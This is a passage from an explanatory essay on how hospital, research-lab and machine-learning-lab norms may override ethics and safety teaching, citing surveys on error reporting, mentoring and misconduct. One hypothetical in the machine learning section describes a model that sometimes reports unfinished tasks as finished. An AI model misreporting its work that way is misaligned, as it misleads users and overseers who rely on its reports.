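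Most of the improvement was among cleaners, laboratory scientists, administrators and other staff who don't treat patients. For doctors, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.98, or almost no change, but the 95% confidence interval (0.58 to 1.64) is also compatible with a large improvement or a large deterioration. Only 75 doctors answered the second survey, compared with 302 in the first. The study had no control group, and the pandemic began between the two surveys. It therefore offers little evidence that Ethos changed how senior doctors treat their juniors, which matters most for trainees.

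### Answering reports

A hospital can teach trainees that reporting is worthwhile by telling them what it did with their reports. American accreditation rules already require something like this. *Improving Resident Physician Participation in Reporting Patient Safety and Quality Concerns* explains that residents must know how to report and must receive summaries of their institution's safety reports. But accreditation staff who visited nearly 300 hospitals found that trainees who reported "received little or no feedback", according to Ready's *Why Physician Trainees Don't Report Possible Medical Errors* (2016). Hospitals had to take part in these visits, but the findings did not affect their accreditation.

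To close this gap, the emergency department where doctors' reports rose sevenfold had a committee review the reports each month and present selected cases, without names, to residents, senior doctors and nursing leaders, along with any changes in policy. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* shows that reports also rose as a share of visits, from 0.07% to 0.44%, so more visits can't explain the increase. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the feedback rather than the new reporting tool.

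A large hospital may receive thousands of reports a year, too many to investigate and answer properly. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, tried a narrower approach with nurses in Los Angeles. Nurses on a unit suggest problems that worry them, and their leaders choose one, such as one kind of medication error. For about three months, the nurses report every example they see, especially near misses. Investigators then interview them about the causes, agree on a plan with the unit's leaders and tell the nurses what will change.

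So far, Seferian and colleagues have shown on three units that the method is practical and that nurses like it. They have also randomly assigned 20 nursing units to the method or usual practice, which should give much better evidence than the emergency department could. But that evidence will be about nurses, who already file most incident reports, whereas trainee doctors may have less time on any one unit to see the results.

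### Taking the blame out

Feedback may not help much if people see a report as an accusation. In the small survey by Anderson and colleagues, two thirds of both residents and attendings felt that filing a report meant writing up the person rather than the problem. Removing names is an obvious remedy. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* tested it indirectly by comparing American residents whose conferences presented cases anonymously with residents whose conferences did not. About 22% of each group had filed a report with their hospital's system in the past year. Anonymity may do little because colleagues can often guess whose patient it was. The two groups also trained in different programmes, which could have hidden a modest effect.

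*Improving Patient Safety Culture Perceptions in Resource-Limited Operating Rooms* (2026) includes a control group, which most of these studies lack. At Sahloul University Hospital in Tunisia, nurses led a programme to introduce the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The share of staff who rated patient safety as at least acceptable rose from 71% to 82%, and was still 81% at follow-up. In the control group it fell from 61% to 54% and then 50%, which could have been chance. The control group also shrank from 140 people to 95, so some of the change may reflect who was left to answer. The programme seems to have improved how staff saw their workplace, but these ratings don't show whether a trainee would interrupt a surgeon.

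### Conferences about systems

Reformed morbidity and mortality conferences examine why the hospital let an error happen, not only what the doctor should have done. Many conferences still have other priorities. In a survey of 151 American programme directors by Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (*Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, 2015), 31% said the main aim was to find errors in the system, and 35% said it was to discuss bad outcomes.

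Radhakrishnan, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum*, describe a more systematic version. Internal medicine residents reviewed 347 consecutive deaths over three and a half years, using worksheets to categorise and track the causes. Because they reviewed every death, nobody had to decide whose case deserved a public discussion, and they had a chance of spotting patterns. Residents doing a review like this might have connected the two patients in Pauline Chen's hospital who were poorly monitored in the same corner room. They would still miss errors that didn't kill anyone, including the near misses that trainees find easiest to hide.

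Other reforms focus on how people talk. *An Exploration of Psychiatry Residents' Morbidity and Mortality Education* (2026) describes a course that begins with nine weekly classes, in which a faculty psychiatrist demonstrates language that doesn't assign blame. Residents then use it in larger conferences through the year. Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, introduced a standard presentation template at the University of Michigan and scored presentations before and after. A better presentation may well help the audience learn, but a resident can fill in the "system factors" box and still not report the next near miss. Blaming "the system" can also become a polite way to end the discussion, as it did when Chen's chief blamed the intensive care unit.

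### Choosing where doctors train

If doctors keep habits from the place where they trained, schools and regulators could send them to places with good habits. Phillips, Holmboe and colleagues (2021), in *Purposeful Imprinting in Graduate Medical Education*, call this purposeful imprinting. They suggest that teachers decide which habits they most want residents to keep and build these into daily work. The American Board of Family Medicine, for example, requires residents to carry out quality improvement projects partly so that their teachers will have to do the same. Regulators could also survey graduates and report back to the programmes that trained them, and funders could reward good results. Medicare and Medicaid spend about $12 billion a year on residency training, but the agency that runs them has no authority to direct what that spending achieves.

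No trial has tested this policy proposal, and the evidence cited for it is weaker than it sounds. Phillips and colleagues write that spending habits last at least 16 to 19 years, but one of the two studies they cite, by Chen and colleagues, no longer detected a difference among doctors that far from residency. Phillips's earlier research found no imprinting on measures of care for chronic disease, and Kissel and Roy found only a small effect among obstetricians. Nobody has shown that a habit of reporting errors survives a move.

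Choosing sites also requires measuring them, and a hospital may have many incident reports because it is dangerous or because its staff report problems openly. A regulator that rewarded low numbers would discourage staff from reporting. Training places are limited too, so if a school moves its students out of a bad hospital, another school may send its own, and the patients there still need doctors.

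### The best-supported remedy and the easiest

Changing how senior doctors behave has the best evidence, because the trial in which a surgeon read either an encouraging or a discouraging script was randomised and measured what students did. There is no proven way, though, to get all of a hospital's attendings to behave like the encouraging surgeon. Vanderbilt's system reaches only the few worst attendings, and Ethos had no detectable effect on what doctors experienced. Among the changes to incident reporting, answering the reports looks the most promising, because the largest rise in reporting by doctors came in a department that did so. That evidence is uncontrolled, and the trial of 20 nursing units is a better test.

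The course is the easiest thing to change, because a school can rewrite it without having to persuade surgeons. In Taiwan, doctors file 1.2% of incident reports and nurses file 68.9%. Yang, Omer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a consensus patient safety curriculum for junior doctors in Taiwan*, suspect that hierarchy and blame discourage reporting there. They ask a panel of experts to agree on what a safety curriculum should contain. Junior doctors may well need such a curriculum, but they will still work in the same hierarchy after completing it.

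## Do research labs and engineering schools show the same pattern?

A doctoral student can also finish an ethics course and return to a lab whose hierarchy the course did not change. The principal investigator, who heads the lab and supervises its students, usually approves the student's project, pays for it from a grant, decides who is listed on a paper and in what order, and writes the references the student needs for the next job. The course may last less than a dozen hours, while the student spends thousands of hours in the lab.

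Residents are also apprentices, but they work under many attendings, and in Toronto the good and bad examples of hand washing roughly cancelled out. A doctoral student may have one supervisor for five years, so there may be nobody to offset a bad example. Changing supervisors is also awkward. *A classroom exercise for improving mentor/mentee relationships* (Klitzman, 2025) describes trainees at an American medical centre who wondered how to change mentors without looking "difficult". The chemist Moniek Tromp said at a conference that the problem for young academics was still "the hierarchy and their dependency" (Research Professional News, *Junior researchers ‘often sacked’ in misconduct cases*).

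Suppose a student has 20 measurements, and one of them spoils an otherwise clear result. Her course taught her to keep it unless she gives a reason in the paper for leaving it out. Her supervisor glances at the graph and says the point looks like a bad run. Deleting it won't cause a symptom that others would notice, such as a patient's fever three days later, so the deletion may never be discovered. In a focus group for *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices*, a researcher described how juniors reason: "my supervisor does this, why I should not do this also".

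### What scientists admitted

An American survey from 2002 is the closest counterpart to the medical survey in which Martinez and colleagues compared training with role models. Melissa Anderson of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed it in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007). They wrote to 4,160 early-career and 3,600 mid-career scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. Of these, 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists replied, giving adjusted response rates of 43% and 52%. The questions covered training, mentoring and eight kinds of problematic behaviour.

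*Do Researchers Learn to Overlook Misbehavior?*, by Heitman, Anestidou and colleagues, reports that a third of the 3,247 scientists surveyed admitted to recently doing at least one thing that other researchers and compliance officers considered serious. The Scientist, apparently citing the same survey, reports that over three years 27.5% had kept inadequate records and 15.3% had deleted outlying data points. Few admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The importance of mentoring* (2008) reports that 56% had cut corners, but this included "inadequate monitoring of research projects because of work overload", which is much less serious than fraud.

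Anderson and her colleagues then estimated how the odds of admitting each kind of behaviour varied with training and mentoring, among scientists of the same sex, field and type of degree. Ethics training could be separate, such as a stand-alone course, or part of ordinary scientific teaching. Mid-career scientists who had received both kinds were less likely to admit to breaking policies, misusing funds or cutting corners. Early-career scientists with ethics training, however, were more likely to admit to problems with data.

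Early-career scientists had lower odds of problematic behaviour if their mentors had helped them with ethics, research or personal matters, but higher odds if their mentors had advised them on finances or on surviving in the profession. According to LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007), survival mentoring was linked to problems with research methods, the use of funds and peer review, as well as fabrication and plagiarism. Among mid-career scientists, mentoring in ethics was associated with lower odds only in the policy category.

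LabOnline's headline is too strong. Early-career scientists with ethics training admitted to more problems in only one of the eight categories. Even if training had no effect, the chance of finding a "significant" link in at least one of eight independent categories would be about one in three. Training may also change what people admit to. A scientist who has taken a course knows that quietly deleting a measurement is a problem, while one who hasn't may think of it as tidying up and answer "never".

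The study found that mentoring did affect trainees' behavior, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The Chronicle concluded nearly the opposite, that guidance from mentors may have little influence, because trainees misbehaved at similar rates with or without formal training. But that comparison is about courses, not mentoring.

### Advice on how to survive

Most advice about surviving in science is probably harmless, and young researchers need to know how to win grants and which journals matter. But such advice could also lead to misconduct. In the earlier example of the student with the awkward measurement, a supervisor who cares about ethics might ask her to write down a rule for excluding bad runs before she looks at another result. One who wants to help her survive might instead tell her that good journals reject messy graphs and that a rival lab will publish by spring.

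The second supervisor has said nothing dishonest and may be right on both points. But the student now has a reason to delete the measurement and an idea of what successful people do. She may even conclude that the supervisor wants her to delete it. The hidden curriculum would then reach her through the informal one, as the supervisor passes on what journals and funders reward. Gowri Gopalakrishna, a Dutch researcher who later studied the same question, described survival mentoring in Times Higher Education's *Half of academics admit to ‘questionable’ research practices* as "more about teaching you to cut corners".

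The survey can't show that the advice came before the misconduct. Fierce competition in a field may lead supervisors to talk more about survival and students to cheat more. A student who is already in trouble may ask for advice on getting out of it, and conscientious students may choose supervisors who discuss ethics. As in Martinez's survey, people who had misbehaved may also have remembered bad examples more readily. People who had fabricated data also had good reason not to reply.

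Twenty years later, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands for *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They asked about fabrication and falsification using a method in which chance partly determines each person's answer, so a "yes" incriminates nobody, but the team could still estimate the rate for the whole group. They estimated that 8.3% had fabricated or falsified something in the past three years.

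They also asked how often people engaged in eleven less serious practices, such as leaving a study's flaws out of the paper, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Researchers with one standard deviation more survival mentoring averaged 0.04 points higher, and those with one standard deviation more mentoring in responsible research averaged 0.02 points lower. The directions match the American results, but the effects are tiny. A 0.04-point difference in the average equals a rise of less than half a point on one of the eleven questions. Neither kind of mentoring was detectably linked to frequent questionable practices, or to fabrication and falsification.

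Pressure to publish (0.10 points higher) and a researcher's own belief in scientific norms (0.12 points lower) had larger effects than supervisors did. The Dutch survey may understate supervisors' influence, because many respondents were professors who had finished their training long before. The response rate was also only about 21% at the universities where the researchers could calculate one. Still, the survey makes it hard to claim that a bad mentor is the main reason scientists misbehave.

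### Do research-ethics courses work?

The NIH has required ethics training for its trainees since 1989, and the National Science Foundation added its own requirement in 2009. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) gives two experts' assessments of whether such training works. Mumford found weak but positive effects, while Kalichman, who looked only at whether people made better ethical decisions, called the evidence equivocal at best. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (2023) gives Kalichman's view that we don't know whether such education works.

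Klitzman cites results similar to those from medical schools. One course raised trainees' knowledge slightly but did not improve their attitudes or decisions. Training also did not make a group of NIH-funded postdoctoral researchers more aware of the rules on authorship. In Klitzman's experience, students in compulsory courses often look bored and dismiss the material as "soft".

Some courses seem to do harm. The National Academies describe a study in which students made worse decisions after training, particularly if they had come to believe that ethical choices could derail a career and that other researchers were unethical. This supports the worry that warning medical students about the wards could backfire. Teaching style may also matter. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Ethics Education and Scientific and Engineering Research*, Mumford said that ethics lessons inside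 ordinary classes were generally ineffective unless students took an active part, and that some of these lessons worsened decisions about handling data.

At the same workshop in 2008, Anderson's *The Contrary Research Environment* argued that training influences scientists far less than what they see around them every day, such as colleagues breaking norms and a review system that seems to favour the well connected. She proposed moving ethics teaching into the lab and sharing it between ethics teachers and working scientists. Like similar reforms on the wards, this depends on senior people's cooperation.

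### Do engineering students stop caring?

Undergraduate engineers mostly learn in classes rather than from one supervisor, so any change in their values would have to come largely from what their programme emphasises and what their classmates admire. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech argues that these influences teach students to care less about the public. She blames three beliefs common in engineering: that social concerns have no place in "real" engineering work, that technical skills are worth more than social ones, and that people succeed or fail on merit.

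Cech followed 326 students at four Massachusetts colleges. More than half were at MIT, where Snyder had described the hidden curriculum a generation earlier. Students rated how much a successful career depended on professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology and understanding how people use machines. They also rated how important it was to them personally to improve society, help others in need, promote racial understanding and be active in their community. Cech combined these last four ratings into a "social consciousness" score. This score and the three career ratings all fell during college. Interest in public welfare did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs, although Cech followed them for only 18 months after graduation.

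*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier paper from the same project, gives more detail on 245 of the students, who rated the importance of several things on a scale from 1 to 5. By the third year, their rating for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55, and their rating for understanding technology's consequences fell from 4.39 to 3.94. Their rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.19.

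Cech attributes the decline to the programmes. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and broad education in their first year lost less social consciousness by their fourth. But first-years who care about society may both notice such teaching more and lose interest more slowly. The emphasis, together with the student's college and sex, explained only about 6% of the variation in how much students changed. Students also thought their programmes placed slightly more emphasis on ethical and social issues in the third year than in the first, which does not fit well with the idea that the programme's message caused the decline.

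In *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) followed a later group at four other universities and repeated Cech's test of social consciousness with nearly the same questions.

| | Cech | Howland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students compared on social consciousness | 326 | 278 |
| Where they studied | MIT, Olin, Smith, Massachusetts at Amherst | Colorado School of Mines, Purdue, Brigham Young, Arizona State |
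| Started college | 2003 | 2015 |
| Social consciousness in first year | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Social consciousness in fourth year | 2.74 | 2.95 |

The later students' score hardly changed. Small samples probably don't explain the disagreement, since a rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a difference this large between the two changes only about 2% of the time. The matching first-year scores are less meaningful than they look, because Howland and colleagues' scale ran from "not important" to "essential", while Cech's ran from "very unimportant" to "very important". A 3 may therefore have meant "very important" to one group and only "somewhat important" to the other.

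When the students were in college may matter more. In Cech's earlier paper, the importance students placed on promoting racial understanding fell further than any other part of the social consciousness score and accounted for nearly half of the total drop. Among Howland and colleagues' students, the importance of racial understanding rose. Howland and colleagues suggest this was because the students were in college during the 2016 election and a national argument about race. If so, the news may have counteracted whatever engineering schools were teaching, or the schools may never have caused the decline that Cech found.

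Howland and colleagues' other results also held steady or improved slightly. The 226 students who answered all three surveys took a short professional ethics test, which asked, for example, what to do when a client wants to hide evidence of possible water contamination. Their average score rose from 5.57 to 5.91 out of 8. Howland and colleagues credit ethics teaching, but they had no comparison group without that teaching, and the students had seen the same questions before. More students came to disagree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. Scores on a questionnaire about making excuses for wrongdoing did not change.

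The students ranked health and safety first of seven considerations in engineering work every time, and social considerations last. The low rank of social considerations fits Cech's account of what engineers value. But the students already ranked them last in their first semester, so they must have brought that view with them. As with Asch's obstetricians, it is hard to separate the effect of what a school teaches from the effect of the kind of students it attracts.

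Together, the two studies show that technical education does not inevitably erode concern for the public, because engineering students at four universities showed no detectable drop in social consciousness over four years. Particular programmes may still erode it. Howland and colleagues did not repeat the career questions on which Cech had found the largest falls, and the two groups of colleges have little in common. Neither study compared engineers with students of other subjects, who may also lose some idealism between 18 and 22. Researchers have begun to repeat the work elsewhere, including at several California State University campuses that mainly serve working-class students, according to *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern* (2025).

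Both studies also measured attitudes rather than conduct. Howland and colleagues describe an earlier study by Harding and others that measured both attitudes and conduct. Over two years, the 450 American engineering students in that study improved at ethical reasoning and volunteered more, but also became more likely to cheat.

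## Could norms in machine learning labs override safety taught in class?

No published study appears to have followed students from an AI safety course into a machine learning lab and recorded whether they acted on what they had been taught. The claim that lab norms could override such a course is therefore an argument by analogy. It is based on the hospital evidence, Anderson's finding that scientists' conduct varied with the kind of mentoring they had received, and interviews about the norms that computer science researchers work under.

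Some researchers study a "hidden curriculum" in computing, but they tend to use the term differently. *Examining Student and Faculty Perspectives on Hidden Curriculum in Computing Education* (2025) uses it for skills and norms that students need but nobody teaches, such as how to use command-line tools or write a CV. Lacking these puts students at a disadvantage, but it doesn't teach them to ignore safety rules.

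In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) reviewed more than 100 syllabuses for AI ethics courses and argued that teaching ethics to individual students does not noticeably change how they do research after the course. They attributed most of the trouble to practices the whole field accepts, including how it funds, reviews and publishes work. Their argument is close to Hafferty's about medical schools and is similarly limited, because syllabuses don't show how students later behave in a lab.

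Machine learning researchers build programs, called models, that learn from examples. A safety course might teach them to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, publish its failures as well as its successes, think about how people could misuse it, and object before a colleague releases something unsafe. The nearest equivalents on a ward are reporting, disclosure and speaking up.

### What students find in the lab

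Students seem to learn how to do research mainly from the people around them. Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020), in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, summarised a discussion at a 2019 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. For many graduate students, they wrote, the adviser and fellow students are the "exemplars and tutors". Advisers may be too busy to explain how science is supposed to work, so students piece it together from their peers, the papers they read and the reviews they receive. They may conclude that a paper only has to beat the best existing result. Some participants found it strange that they had earned a doctorate without ever taking a class in research methods. (They had chosen to attend a workshop about the field's faults, so they were probably more critical than most.)

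In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work for society. Nine of the researchers worked mainly on AI or a closely related area. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work cause some. Yet none made a practice of thinking about them in advance. They did so when a grant application or a conference required a statement, or after something had gone wrong. Four said they spent no time on it at all.

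Several researchers assumed that their university's ethics board would catch any problems. Such boards protect the people who take part in a study, and American rules bar them from considering wider effects on society, so a researcher may be relying on the board to catch problems it isn't allowed to consider.

These interviews are several years old, and they are about harm to society rather than concealed errors. But the gap between belief and conduct resembles the one Snow found in nursing students' hand washing.

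The pressure to beat the best existing result seems to vary between fields. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI models by score. All three who worked on language said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top models. The two who studied how people use computers reported no such pressure, and neither did the two who worked on systems and privacy, where reviewers care more about proofs. Groups of two and three are too small to establish a difference between fields, though the difference is plausible.

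Sadeghi and colleagues also concluded that all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards before the study. The description better fits the language researchers, who knew that companies could tune a model to a test but still had to report the scores because reviewers wanted them.

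Publishing quickly matters as well. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between March and August 2025 with 26 researchers who apply AI to social problems such as homelessness. One explained that a doctoral student can spend months getting a system to work for a partner organisation, with no clear route to a paper, while peers publish three papers a year. Some safety work has the same drawback. A student may spend a month finding out why a model occasionally behaves strangely and still have nothing to publish.

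The interviews describe researchers who are in a hurry, have a strong sense of what reviewers want, and often leave it to somebody else to consider the consequences. None of this evidence shows researchers hiding a danger.

### Carrying the mechanisms across

The closest thing in a lab to an unreported drug error is probably an unreported case of test set contamination. Researchers train a model on one collection of examples and measure it on another, the test set. If test questions have slipped into the training material, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will be too high. A student who notices this and says nothing is in much the same position as the resident who kept quiet about the double dose, because nobody is visibly worse off and nobody else may ever find out.

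Odd behaviour is even easier to leave out. Suppose a model sometimes reports unfinished tasks as finished. If the paper is about the model's speed, the student can omit this without writing anything false.

Ordinary mistakes are common in published machine learning papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to check 2,500 papers from leading venues for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. People who checked a sample of 316 flagged errors confirmed 83% of them. The system missed 40% of the errors the researchers planted to test it. If both rates hold generally, the true average is about 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.6, or 6.5 errors per paper.

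Most of these errors are minor, and there is no reason to think the authors knew about them. The checker could examine only what was written in the papers, so it would miss a leaked test question or a strange result that someone left out. Counting medical errors from patients' records has the same limitation.

Researchers who discover an error after publication have few good ways to correct it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote that the largest machine learning conferences had no process for attaching corrections to a paper and no power to make authors withdraw one. Authors rarely withdrew papers voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. In one case, a researcher found that a new training method had looked good because its authors had set up the rival method badly. He said the field wouldn't value a paper pointing this out, and he never documented it anywhere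 except on Twitter. (Schaeffer and colleagues were arguing for a new conference track for such critiques, and they acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal.)

Deference probably works differently in a lab than in a clinic, because the adviser has a direct stake in the result. Academics in computing usually publish jointly with the students they supervise, so an adviser may lose a paper if a student raises a safety concern, whereas an attending may be embarrassed by an incident report. *Rethinking How We Discuss the Guidance of Student Researchers in Computing* (2025) points out that joint publication creates a conflict of interest, since the adviser benefits differently from a student's productivity than from the student's learning.

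Students may also assume that their adviser has already thought of the problem. Five of the ten junior researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed depended on their advisers to spot bad consequences. One thought that advisers with enough time in the field had probably already seen the possible problems. Srivastava's two physicians may have reasoned similarly. But deference can also help. Another student learned something about safety when their adviser, who had the authority to say no, turned down a research idea because people might misuse it.

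There is little direct evidence on whether students in machine learning labs copy their seniors' habits. Seven of the eight researchers in the leaderboard study chose AI models mainly on their peers' recommendations, and one picked ChatGPT because colleagues in the lab had started using it. This shows that habits spread through labs, but choosing a popular tool is harmless. Sodhani and colleagues list more damaging habits, such as leaving out datasets on which a method did badly or picking only the most flattering examples. Nobody seems to have observed whether students do these things more often when their seniors do, as the hidden observers in Toronto did with hand washing.

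The evidence about rewards is better. One researcher in the study by Majumdar and colleagues could publish work on social problems only by presenting it as a paper about methods, and spent a lot of effort on technical improvements of little use. One of the study's authors described adding trivial theorems to satisfy traditional reviewers. These researchers learned what to do from what the field accepted, without being told, so this is the hidden curriculum in the strict sense. Trivial theorems are harmless, but the same pressure could lead someone to leave out an inconvenient test.

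### The week before a deadline

Suppose a doctoral student has trained a model to answer questions about drug doses. It gets 840 of 1,000 test questions right, compared with 810 for the best earlier model. A week before the conference deadline, she finds that 120 of the test questions were also in her training data.

| Test questions | Her model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 810 (81.0%) |
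| The 120 that leaked | 114 (95.0%) | 88 (73.3%) |
| The other 880 | 726 (82.5%) | 722 (82.0%) |

Without the leaked questions, her lead shrinks from 30 answers to four, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The error also matters for safety because a clinic might one day rely on the higher score when deciding whether to trust the model.

Her course taught her to report such things, and she has less doubt than the student who saw the catheter go in, because she can count the answers again in a few minutes. She takes the table to her adviser, who says that every large training set has some overlap, that reviewers know this, and that the lab can clean it up in the next version. He is partly right, and he has not asked her to lie. A labmate adds that his own paper had the same problem last year and was accepted.

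She now has to weigh a lecture from two years ago against the views of her adviser, who pays her and will write her references. She also knows that reviewers will probably like a three-point lead and be unimpressed by half a point. If she submits the 84%, she will have followed the informal curriculum she learned from her adviser and labmate, and the hidden curriculum she learned from what the conference rewards. Next year, a new student will find the leak in her files and ask about it, and she will know the usual answer.

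If she had taken the same course but worked in a different lab, her adviser might have asked her to report both scores and drop the claim to have beaten the earlier model. At the next lab meeting, he might have thanked her for catching the leak and described one that he missed as a student. The paper could still have been rejected, but the field holds several big conferences a year, so they would have lost months rather than years.

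In the same week, she notices that the model occasionally recommends ten times the safe dose. This is harder to raise than the leak, because no rule about test data covers it and the paper is about average accuracy. The first adviser could reasonably call it a topic for another paper, but if nobody writes that paper, the people who later use the model won't know about the error.

### Where a lab differs from a ward

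A machine learning lab has no patients, and a student there may never meet anyone her model affects. One professor told Do and colleagues that researchers have to get "really worked up" about consequences because academia has none. This could make it easier to stay silent in a lab than on a ward.

But a lab also removes some of the obstacles to speaking up. A student who sees a surgeon make a mistake may have only seconds to respond, and has to interrupt the operation to do it. If a test question leaks into a model's training data, it stays in the files, so a student can check it overnight, ask a friend to repeat the analysis and raise it in private.

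Labs usually have no equivalent of a hospital's incident report. Universities investigate fraud, but a leaked test set is normally an honest mistake, so a student who finds one has nowhere obvious to report it. Hospital studies often measure silence by counting reports, but researchers would learn almost nothing about what labs teach by doing the same.

The biggest problem with the analogy is that machine learning students may get little safety teaching for lab norms to override. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites one study in which only 12% of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content, and another in which 33% of 250 computing programmes required a separate ethics course. The second figure excludes ethics taught inside technical courses, and ethics teaching may not cover safety. Some academics in Do's study believed that most students now took ethics courses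 and were well prepared, but students and junior academics often felt unable to deal with ethical problems without help. Like residents who never learned to file a report, these students may be learning about safety only in the lab.

Students may also care more about safety than their seniors do. A professor of language processing told Do and colleagues that the new generation was more concerned about such matters, perhaps because of ethics classes. Another academic described a student who used something from an ethics class to point out a serious issue that the academic had missed. In this one anecdote, classroom teaching survived in a lab, but it depended on a senior who was willing to listen. Cech found that engineering students' concern for society fell during college, but the later study that repeated part of the work found no drop.

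There is some limited evidence that computer scientists as a group are paying more attention to society. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed about 102,000 AI papers for sentences about ethical values or social problems. Teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of these sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024. But the share written by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 26% to 4%, which would raise the share of all other teams. The proportion of societal sentences across all the papers showed no clear trend. A paper that mentions fairness in its introduction can also still leave out a failed test.

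A student who joins a safety lab will presumably hear more about safety, but she may not see every good habit practised. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie judged all the papers alone. The pattern still suggests that a student in this field would learn to write about limitations before learning to invite outsiders to look for them.

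### What companies show students

Students can find role models in industry as well as among their academic advisers. All 20 researchers in Do's study had worked or collaborated with industry, and students who hope for a job at an AI company have reason to notice what companies do.

Some companies have written policies that encourage people to speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' published plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Anthropic and G42 arguably made the strongest commitments on speaking up. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75% on this, Microsoft for offering anonymous channels and protection from retaliation, and xAI for promising to protect whistleblowers.

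The plans covered everyday habits much less. On risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, including Google DeepMind at 10%. Anthropic scored 50%. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for plans to hold regular safety drills, interview engineers about early warning signs and make attention to risk part of their daily work. All these scores measure promises, which resemble a medical school's formal curriculum. They can't show what happens to an engineer who uses the anonymous channel a week before a launch.

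Companies also teach by example when they compete in public. One researcher interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues brought up Meta's Llama 4. Before releasing it, Meta privately tested many versions on a popular leaderboard, and the version it entered differed substantially from the one it released. A student could learn from this that leading companies choose whichever version scores best, and also that people find out about it.

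### A survey for machine learning students

Martinez and colleagues asked medical trainees separately about their teaching, their role models and what they had done after a harmful error. A similar survey would suit machine learning. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 67% of whom admitted to selective reporting, and suggests that a similar one would be easy to run in machine learning.

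| What to measure | What to ask the student | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | How many hours of class covered leaked test data, model failures and misuse? | University course records |
| Good role models | In the past year, how often did a senior report a result that weakened a paper? | Answers from others in the same lab |
| Bad role models | How often did a senior leave such a result out? | Answers from others in the same lab |
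| Conduct | When you last found a problem in your own results, whom did you tell, and did the paper mention it? | A task with a planted problem |

Asking labmates would guard against the selective memory that may have affected Martinez's survey. Surveying students before they join a lab would help separate the lab's influence from their choice of adviser.

For the most sensitive questions, the survey could protect students by randomizing some of their answers, as the Dutch survey of researchers did. Suppose each student privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and truthfully otherwise. If 30% of students say yes, about 17 percentage points come from those who rolled a one. The other 13 come from the two thirds who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%. The method needs a large sample, because even with 600 students the estimate would be uncertain by five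 or six percentage points either way.

The planted problem would measure conduct directly. Researchers could pay students to evaluate a small model after the test questions had leaked into its training data, and count how many students mentioned the leak. They could also randomly vary what the scientist in charge says beforehand, as in the simulated operation. The scientist could tell half the students that the team wants to know about anything odd, and the other half that the team is late and needs a high score. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

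To find out whether labs override courses, researchers would have to compare the effect of teaching in different kinds of lab. Suppose that in labs where seniors discuss bad results, 50% of untaught students and 70% of taught students mention the leak. In labs where seniors hide bad results, the figures might be 30% and 50%. Those labs would lower reporting in both groups, but the course would still add 20 percentage points. If the figures there were instead 30% and 32%, the labs would have cancelled almost all of the course's effect. As with wards, researchers would need many labs to tell these results apart.

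### Courses that reach into the lab

Most attempts to improve ethics teaching in computing have moved it closer to technical work. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes a programme at Harvard that adds short ethics modules to core computer science courses. Its founders had noticed that computer scientists easily forget ethical concerns when they concentrate on a technical problem, and they hoped that regular practice would make ethical thinking a habit. This is probably better than one separate course, but the modules don't involve the adviser who will later tell students to "clean it up in the next version".

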